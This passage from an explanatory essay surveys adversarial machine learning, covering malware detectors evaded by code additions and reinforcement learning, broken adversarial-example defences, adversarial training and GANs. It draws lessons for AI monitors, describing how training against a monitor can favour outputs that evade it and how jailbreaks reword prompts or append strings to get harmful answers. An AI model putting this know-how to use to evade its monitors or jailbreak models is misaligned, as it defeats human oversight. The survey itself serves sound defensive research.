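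Pierazzi and colleagues attacked real Android apps, where the side effects are larger. Their targets were DREBIN, a linear classifier, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The researchers knew everything about both classifiers. Their attack added code from harmless apps but kept it from running, so the malicious behaviour didn't change. They had about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,952 malicious apps used for testing, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108.

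All the caught apps that the editing tool could process without an error got past both classifiers. The edits usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Hardening had reduced detections by 1,222 and gave no protection against this attack, because one piece of borrowed code adds many features. Changing more features therefore doesn't take proportionately more work. The researchers confirmed that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, but relied on the design of the attack to preserve the malicious behaviour.

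### Rewarding a learner for getting past the classifier

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent using a malware detector's verdict as the reward (*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). This closely resembles training an AI system against a monitor. The detector combined many small decision trees and was trained on 100,000 Windows programs. At the threshold they chose, it caught about 90% of malware with a false positive rate of about 1%. They did not update the detector while the agent trained.

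The learner received a summary of a malicious file and chose from a list of edits that were supposed to leave the program working. After each edit it earned 10 points if the classifier passed the file and nothing otherwise, with up to ten edits per file. Anderson and colleagues trained one learner on each of four collections of malware, with a budget of 50,000 edits, and tested it on 200 files it had not seen. They compared it with edits chosen at random:

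| Malware collection | Evasion by the trained learner | Evasion by random edits |
|---|---|---|
| General malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a family of viruses | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a family of adware | 19% | 18% |

Training raised the success rate by one to three percentage points. Each test used at most 200 files, so even three points is about six files, a difference that could be due to chance. The learner did tend to need fewer edits per success. On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, random edits reduced detections about as much as the learner's edits did.

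The random results are stronger evidence about the detector than about the learner. If nearly a quarter of malicious files can get past the detector after random edits, an optimiser doesn't need a clever strategy. The same would apply to a monitor that misses some of an AI model's misconduct because of how it happens to be worded, since training can make the wordings that get through more common.

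The reward was also incomplete because it reflected the classifier's verdict but not whether the malware still worked, which depended entirely on the list of edits being safe. When the researchers ran ten of the files that evaded the classifier, only eight worked properly. If that share held for all such files, the true evasion rate for general malware would be about 19% rather than 24%.

Retraining the classifier on 1,543 evasive ransomware files cut the learner's evasion rate on new ransomware from 12% to 8%. This drop probably overstates how well the defence works, because the learner was not retrained against the new classifier. Anderson and colleagues also found that their editing software left recognisable traces in the files, so the classifier might have learned to detect the software rather than malware.

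Later learners evaded detection more often. *MERLIN* (2022) reports evasion rates of 98% and 100% against two neural-network classifiers. Changing the learning method to a policy gradient raised the rate from 67% to 74.2% against a tree-based classifier and from 30% to 70% against a well-known commercial antivirus product.

### Classifiers whose score additions cannot lower

Most of these attacks add harmless-looking material to a file. Microsoft describes this as something attackers do routinely, so it isn't only a laboratory method. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a classifier for which it can't work. A classifier f is monotonic if

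x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is smaller in x′ than in x. Increasing a feature can then raise the score or leave it alone, but never lower it. An attacker who can only add features therefore can't turn a detection into a miss, even with full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited additions.

The guarantee is only as good as the assumption that the attacker can't remove features, so Incer and colleagues went through the available features one category at a time:

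| Feature | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions the program uses | Kept | Easy to add, but the malware usually needs the ones it has |
| Files it reads, writes or deletes | Kept | Ransomware, for example, has to read and write most files on the disk |
| Lack of a trusted company's digital signature | Kept | Anyone can remove a signature, but a malware writer can hardly obtain one |
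| Network addresses it contacts | Dropped | The attacker can move to another server |
| Names of the markers that prevent repeat infection | Dropped | The attacker can rename them, as with Cohen's 1234567 |
| Descriptive data in the file's header | Dropped | Easy to rewrite |

These are judgements about how hard a feature is to remove, and the researchers claim only that removing the ones they kept is "not trivial". The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the malware to do the same harm in another way. Someone building a monitor for an AI system must similarly judge which signs of misconduct a model can't avoid leaving. Korbak and colleagues make such a judgement when they argue that hard tasks force a model to write out some of its thinking.

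Incer and colleagues trained and tested their monotonic classifier on more than a million programs. Averaged over five test dates, it caught 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The monotonic classifier caught about 13 percentage points less because it has fewer features and can't count anything harmless in a program's favour. If a malicious program differs from a legitimate one only in lacking some reassuring feature, a monotonic classifier can't flag the malicious program without also flagging the legitimate one.

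Flagging a file if either the monotonic or the ordinary classifier detects malware recovers most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of malware with a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier accounted for 56 of those percentage points, and an attacker can't undo these detections by adding content to a file. The other 17 points depend on the ordinary classifier and could disappear under attack.

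Pierazzi and colleagues objected that choosing the features by hand takes a lot of time. They also raised the possibility of doing the reverse and adding a minimal amount of malicious code to a harmless app, which might keep the score low enough to pass.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) extends the approach to behavioural detection. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) identifies two ways to make a detector robust. One is to use only features that are hard for the attacker to change, and the other is to apply a monotonic classifier to features that the attacker can only increase. The paper also proves that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if the features are suitably processed.

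### Accuracy in date order

Detectors also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them in particular, because both malware and ordinary software change. Many published tests hid this. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, asked whether Android malware detection was a solved problem, given published F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with the true positive rate R:

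F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They argued that two biases commonly inflated such scores. One was training on apps newer than some of the test apps, which gives the classifier information from the future. The other was testing on an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless apps. For example, a detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.92 if half the apps are malicious, but only 0.77 if a tenth are.

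Incer and colleagues' tests show what happens in date order. They trained both of their classifiers on scans from before 22 March 2013 and then tested them on later and later files without retraining. The last row shows classifiers that they retrained on scans from before June 2014:

| Files from just after | Ordinary: malware caught | Ordinary: false positives | Monotonic: malware caught | Monotonic: false positives |
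|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2013 | 68.1% | 0.9% | 57.1% | 1.0% |
| 28 July 2013 | 71.1% | 1.7% | 61.3% | 2.0% |
| 18 November 2013 | 67.5% | 5.7% | 54.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 February 2014 | 58.0% | 9.6% | 49.4% | 9.1% |
| 3 June 2014 | 46.6% | 3.8% | 44.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 June 2014, after retraining | 76.9% | 0.9% | 57.2% | 1.1% |

The false alarm rate rose before the detection rate fell. By February 2014, both classifiers were wrongly flagging more than 9% of harmless files, up from about 1% at the start, which would make them unusable for many purposes. Retraining restored both, but *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

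Newer benchmarks deliberately include difficult cases. *EMBER2024* (2025) provides data on more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files in six formats. It also includes a separate challenge set for studying evasive malware, which its creators believe is the first of its kind. After examining evasive files and emerging malware families, they called for more work on robust classifiers.

### Which features last

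The attacks suggest that detectors fail quickly when they rely on surface features that are easy to change, and last longer when they rely on features the malware needs to do harm. The results in date order support this only weakly. Over the 15 months in the table, the ordinary classifier lost 21 points of detection and the monotonic one lost 13. But when the two were trained on data up to November 2013, both lost about 26 points by the following June. Features that an attacker can't easily remove from one piece of malware may still be missing from later malware that someone else wrote for a different purpose.

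In *More Is Never Less* (November 2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro separate the effects of deliberate evasion from those of the passage of time. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, training detectors on apps from 2021 and updating them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. Of the distinct text features in the test period, 85% had not occurred in the training year, and a detector with a fixed list of features ignores all of these.

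Their own detector, MalSets, converts every feature into numbers with a general language model, so it can use features that weren't in its training data. It then keeps only the highest value on each of 200 scales, because adding harmless material to an app can't reduce a maximum as it can a sum. A final step combines the 200 values with weights that are never negative, so the final score is monotonic.

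Herzog and colleagues let attackers add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app that a detector had caught. These are the average success rates:

| How the attacker chose the additions | Detectors without the monotonic constraint | Monotonic detectors |
|---|---|---|
| At random, knowing nothing | 62.3% | 0% |
| At random, from additions that the detector would register | 82.8% | 0% |
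| At random, keeping those that lowered the score | 89.5% | 0% |
| By a guided search using test queries | 61.3% | 0% |
| With full knowledge of the detector | 96.4% | 0% |

As in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, random changes achieved much of what a sophisticated attack did. The zeros follow from the mathematics, so they confirm only that the detectors worked as designed. The test excluded attackers who remove or disguise malicious code, so the zeros don't show how well the detectors would resist them. Herzog and colleagues also calculated the effects of the additions from stored measurements, without rebuilding each app.

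The monotonicity constraint still lowered performance. MalSets had an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.48 for the same design without the constraint. Older monotonic detectors scored 0.24 or below. MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, though several by less than one percentage point, so a better representation of the features can make up for much of the loss. Even the best score is far below the 0.99 reported in some earlier publications, but those used different data and labelling rules, so the scores are not directly comparable.

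In a last test, the attacker altered all new malware with full knowledge of the current detector, and the altered apps went into the monthly updates. DREBIN never recovered and missed all the malware. The unconstrained version of MalSets did recover. The attacker's success rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and F1 reached 0.37, nearly as high as for MalSets itself. One likely reason is that the attacker drew on a fixed stock of harmless code, which the detector could learn to treat as a warning sign through retraining, as spam filters did with good words.

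The attacker then switched to altering each app until the detector was confident that it was harmless. The monthly updates used the apps that the detector was least sure about, so the altered apps were unlikely to reach the human labellers. The attacker's success rate stayed at 24.5%, but the unconstrained detector's F1 fell to 0.30, while the F1 of MalSets stayed at 0.38.

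## Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

Someone who alters a digital photograph has more freedom than a spammer or a malware writer, because a picture doesn't have to persuade a reader or run as a program, and each pixel can take almost any value. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a photo of a tabby cat that a network recognises with 88% confidence. After a change that people can't see, the network labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

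### Following the gradient

A network is trained using a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each quantity it depends on. Training takes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. In Carlini's words, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," because the same software can do both.

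The simplest version needs only one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the formula

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same small amount ε.

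A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, much as the early spam filters added up the weights of words. If the attacker shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight, the score changes by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. The change to any one pixel never exceeds ε, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.05, and ε is 0.01. In an image with 100 pixel values, the attack moves the score by 0.05. In one with 150,000, about the number in a small colour photograph, it moves the score by 75. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score of the larger image by only about 0.2. A network can therefore cope well with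 random noise and still fail against changes that somebody has chosen.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed one example in which a large network misclassified a photograph with ε at 0.007, which is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

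Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were much less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear argument therefore explains how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

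Attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here α is the size of a step, and Π brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to within that limit. This method, projected gradient descent, became the standard test for defences. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the limit. Many of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The usual limit there is 8/255 per pixel value, or 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

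### Ten detectors

Classifying altered images correctly proved so difficult that several groups instead tried to detect them and have the system refuse to answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded them all. Five of the detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

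One defence added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that recognises the ten handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker didn't try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the network with the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence. They also attacked without access to the network's parameters, by altering images to fool a substitute they had trained on different data. Those images fooled the real network 98% of the time.

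Another detector read the classifier's internal activations, as probes do in some monitors of AI systems. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger attack that ignored the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of those images, with a false positive rate of 28%. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, they evaded both. The average change to the image was 34% larger but still invisible.

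To attack the classifier and the detector at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function in which "detected" was one more class, then searched for an image that the function would put in any wrong class except "detected". The details of this function mattered a great deal. One detector switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the network's answers varied. The first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that the way they had scaled the function gave gradient descent little useful information, and a better function got past the detector. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the detector was fairly robust.

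Another detector relied on a quirk of the standard collection of handwritten digits. The pixels around the border of those images are almost always completely black, and existing attacks happened to leave faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the border. On photographs, which have no such border, the detector's test showed no difference between altered and ordinary images.

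### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine owed their apparent strength to a gradient that was missing or misleading. The networks still made mistakes on slightly altered images, but the usual search could no longer find those images. Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which this happens and found a way round each:

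| How the defence hides the gradient | Example | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no useful gradient | Compressing the image before classifying it | Run the step as normal, but replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| The network's behaviour is random | Applying a random transformation to each image | Average the gradient over many random draws |
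| The calculation is so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes | Cleaning up the image in a repeated loop | Search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged |

For the first kind, even a very crude approximation can work. A compressed image looks much like the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the compression did nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still reaches an adversarial example.

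These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues tested each one alone, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images, and they kept 47% and 15%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. One is that an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the image with another one. If it fails, it isn't working properly, and its failures on small changes are weak evidence that the defence works. Another sign is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.

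### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

After these results, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences had faced such tests in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. To find out whether the better testing had produced better defences, they examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them.

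One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of a network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image altered which values survived, so the network's output changed abruptly and its gradient became useless to an attacker. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined this defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

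Another defence was a detector that added random noise to each image and checked how much the network's scores changed. Existing attacks tended to produce images that the network classified with either unusually high or very low confidence, and the detector could pick out both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the network gave it the same scores as a genuine photograph from another class, and made sure the scores still matched when noise was added. The detector had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it flagged none of these images, even though it wrongly flagged some ordinary photographs.

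Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. But no single attack worked on all thirteen defences. Someone had to study each defence and decide which part to target, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this work can't be automated. A defence may therefore survive its designers' own attacks only because they didn't find the right one.

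| Review | Defences tested | Defences that fell | Designers who had used adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them partly | About a third |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all |

Carlini took part in all three reviews, so they aren't independent samples of the field. Athalye and colleagues also left out defences that came with a mathematical proof. But a successful attack is easy to check, and all three teams released their code. In 2020, the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other didn't reply.

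### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting that someone has tampered with an image sounds easier than working out what the image originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector is robust up to distance ε around a photograph x. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Now an attacker changes x into x̂, moving it by at most ε/2. Tramèr builds a classifier that recovers the right label:

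1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

In the first case, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. In the second case, the search always finds an image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. A detector that withstands changes of size ε can therefore be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2.

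A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 into a detector for changes of size ε. The detector rejects every image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The "nearly" in the title refers to this factor of two and to a difference in speed, because the search in the second step would take far too long in practice. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for a problem on which every fast classifier fails. Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing time would help much with classification, since the best methods seem to lack training data rather than computing power. If he is right, a claim about a robust detector deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about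 a classifier.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One paper's results, for example, implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Stronger attacks had already broken several of these detectors. When robustness was proved mathematically, the results for the two tasks matched almost exactly. The best proven classifier reached 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a proven detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

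The theorem concerns tampering with an original that has a correct label, and it requires a measure of the distance between the original and the altered version. A monitor that looks for misconduct in an AI system's work usually has no such original to compare with, so the theorem doesn't directly limit what the monitor can do.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes no attempt to block the attacker's search. It runs the attack during training and teaches the network the right answers. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, and a network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a min-max problem:

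min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, L is the loss, and E is the average over images. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that most increases the current network's loss, while in the outer problem the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst change. In each training step, the trainer attacks a batch of images with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.

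If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network, so the method depends on how well the attack estimates it. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It reached similar losses each time, which suggests that it seldom misses a much worse change that a similar search could find. One-step attacks were not good enough for training when they allowed larger changes, because they produced such a narrow range of altered images that the network learned to handle those but had no defence against attacks with more steps.

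On CIFAR-10, the trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. It scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had used in training, and 45.8% against a stronger twenty-step attack. Accuracy was thus only 4.2 percentage points lower against the stronger attack than against the one used in training. The following year, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the network's accuracy below 47%.

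This defence probably lasted partly because the network faces a new attack, aimed at its current parameters, in every training step. Lowd and Meek, by contrast, retrained spam filters on a batch of disguises made for the old filter. Adversarial training also leaves the gradient usable, so an attack on the finished network is a real test of it. And the trainer always knows the correct label, because a change of 8/255 per pixel doesn't turn a cat into a dog. Many other fields lack this advantage. If a model finds a new way to write code, for example, somebody may have to work out whether it still counts as cheating.

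The protection comes at the expense of ordinary accuracy. The network that scored 87.3% on unaltered images would have scored 95.2% with normal training. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some tasks such a trade-off is unavoidable, and Tramèr's theorem extends their result to detectors. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss for all 186 models in RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defences with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. These are the results for the three collections of images with a limit on each pixel value:

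| Images | Limit | Models | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with a normally trained network of the same design, or of a similar one if Bunzel couldn't find a figure for the same design.

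As of July 2026, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%. The model that achieved it classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary models. It combines adversarial training with a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. On ImageNet, the most robust model scored 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on unaltered images.

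Adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation as normal training, according to *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), and it may not protect against kinds of changes that weren't used in training. Stalder and colleagues reduced the computation by adding random noise to each image and then smoothing it, and their best model ranked second against AutoAttack. Randomness can still make a defence look stronger than it is. In one of their smaller networks, the noise and smoothing raised robust accuracy from 58.3% to 67.2%. An attack that averaged over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, brought it back down to 62.4%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from hiding the gradient.

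A robust accuracy of 75% gives less protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that an attacker facing a classifier with 70% robust accuracy can try four times and will probably succeed once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. At the record robust accuracy of 75.28%, it would be 68%. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini said that cryptographers aim to keep an attacker's chance of success at 1 in 2¹²⁸ and consider a system broken if it rises to 1 in 2¹²⁷. He put the usual chance in machine learning at one in two.

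### The warning to alignment researchers

Carlini presented the history of this field to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. He showed a graph of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which in 2020 had been on course to reach about 90% within a few years but had since levelled off. The record has still risen by nearly 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, though the model that held it in July 2026 dated from 2024.

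To show how poor the testing still was, Carlini attacked a defence that had appeared that year at a top computer security conference. The network had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should make a classifier worse. He reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction should therefore lower accuracy. He changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%. He told Cognitive Revolution that breaking this defence had taken him an hour or two. Athalye and colleagues had described misleading gradients years earlier, but neither the designers nor the reviewers noticed the problem.

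He advised avoiding any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. Training an AI system against a monitor would be such a problem if it required the monitor to be right about every output an optimiser could find. It might not be if the training searches less thoroughly than an attacker does. It also might not be if the gradient, which here changes the policy's parameters rather than a single input, leads more easily to honest work than to evasion.

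Carlini acknowledged that his field may have made its task too hard by giving the attacker full access to the network and control over every pixel. In his earlier slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he distinguished robustness against the worst possible attack from robustness against practical attacks, and wrote of the latter that "we still have a chance". He also said he had been surprised by the success of one result, defences for ImageNet that come with a mathematical guarantee.

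He defended worst-case testing even for systems that nobody is attacking. If a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance. This argument is a reason to trust a system that passes the test, but we can conclude much less about a system that fails, since training might never come across the flaw.

Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time than his own field in defining the goal. For images, the goal is to give the original label. Nobody has a formula for whether a model has explained how to build a bomb, and a gradient attack also needs a smooth measure of how close it has come. Attackers have used substitutes, such as the probability that the reply begins with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". This sometimes works, but when it fails, another way of asking might still succeed. Text also consists of separate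 words and symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts as he can a pixel. So far the record for language models looks similar to that for image classifiers, since models that refuse a harmful request often answer it after somebody rewords it or adds a suitable string of characters.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because text gives the attacker fewer dimensions to work with. An image classifier may take in a million continuously adjustable numbers, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand. By the linear argument, this leaves less room for small changes to add up. But he worried that nobody could tell whether a defence had succeeded. He could find out within two days whether a new defence for images worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to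 do that for a language model.

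## Models trained against a learned judge

Training against a monitor changes the model rather than a single image, so it affects everything the model produces afterwards. Researchers have long trained models against a learned judge, a network that scores another model's outputs. Results differ greatly between methods in which the judge keeps learning alongside the model and those in which researchers freeze it beforehand.

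### A judge that keeps learning

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The discriminator sees real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. Both networks train on the same objective:

min over G of max over D of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

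Here x is a real picture, z the random numbers, G(z) a generated picture, and D the discriminator's estimate. Training the discriminator raises the total by making its estimates high for real pictures and low for generated ones. Training the generator lowers the total by making it produce pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator learns as well as it possibly can. For any picture x, the objective contains log D(x) with weight p_data(x) and log(1 − D(x)) with weight p_generator(x). An expression of the form a·log y + b·log(1 − y) is largest at y = a/(a + b), so the best possible discriminator is

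D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generator(x))

If the generator produces every picture exactly as often as it occurs in the real data, D* is one half everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than toss a coin. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved the converse. With D* in the objective, the total becomes

−log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_generator)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator can therefore reach the minimum only by matching the data. At that point the discriminator is at chance because there is no difference left to detect.

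In practice, the researchers updated the discriminator once, then the generator once, and repeated this with fresh samples. They proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data if the discriminator reaches its optimum after each small change to the generator. Goodfellow's own *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof doesn't cover real neural networks, because it assumes that training adjusts the probabilities directly rather than through a network's parameters.

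### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

An invented example shows why the updates matter. Half of the real pictures show cats, but the generator makes too few cats and too many birds:

| | Share of real pictures | Share of generated pictures | Best estimate that a picture is real | Best estimate after the generator switches to cats only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 20% | 71% | 33% |
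| Dogs | 30% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Birds | 20% | 50% | 29% | 100% |

At first the discriminator correctly pushes the generator towards making more cats. But if the researchers freeze the discriminator, it gives a cat picture 71% no matter how many cats the generator has already made. The generator then does best by making only the one cat picture with the highest score. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this could happen if the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator. Researchers now call it mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster in the data.

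The last column shows the scores after the discriminator is updated following the collapse. Cats now score low, and the generator can get a perfect score by switching entirely to dogs or birds. The two networks can keep adjusting to each other like this indefinitely, much as the results of Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter alternated between two levels. Frequent updates help because they lower the score for cats before the generator has stopped producing everything else.

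### Imitation by policy gradient

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the same idea to policies that act over many steps, such as controllers for simulated robots. The learner has recordings of an expert but no reward, and it can't ask the expert for more. Copying the recorded actions one by one takes a lot of data, because small mistakes lead the learner into situations that the expert never faced, where it makes further mistakes. Ho and Ermon instead trained a discriminator to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the objective as

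min over π of max over D of E_learner[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

where s is a situation, a the action taken in it, and D(s, a) the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Update the discriminator on the new recordings and the expert's.
3. Use a policy gradient to make actions more likely if the discriminator attributes them to the expert.

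The third step, like Anderson and colleagues' malware experiment, uses reinforcement learning with a detector's verdict as the reward. Here, though, the learner can succeed by behaving as the expert does. Ho and Ermon define a policy's occupancy measure as how often it meets each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's measure also acts as the expert does.

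This guarantee requires a judge that can express any preference among actions. Ho and Ermon point out that earlier methods limited the judge to weighted sums of a few chosen features, and that a learner can satisfy every such judge without acting like the expert. For example, a car that weaves equally far to the left and right has the same average position in its lane as a car that drives straight. They also explain that a perfect match to a limited set of recordings is undesirable, because the learner would avoid every situation that the expert happened not to meet. Their practical method penalises differences more smoothly, and outperformed competing methods by a wide margin on simulated control tasks.

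FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates imitation as relatively safe for a similar reason. The model is trained only to match demonstrations, and the closest equivalent to exploiting the judge is overfitting to them, which is fairly harmless. But imitation can't take a model much beyond human performance.

### Reading a detector at chance

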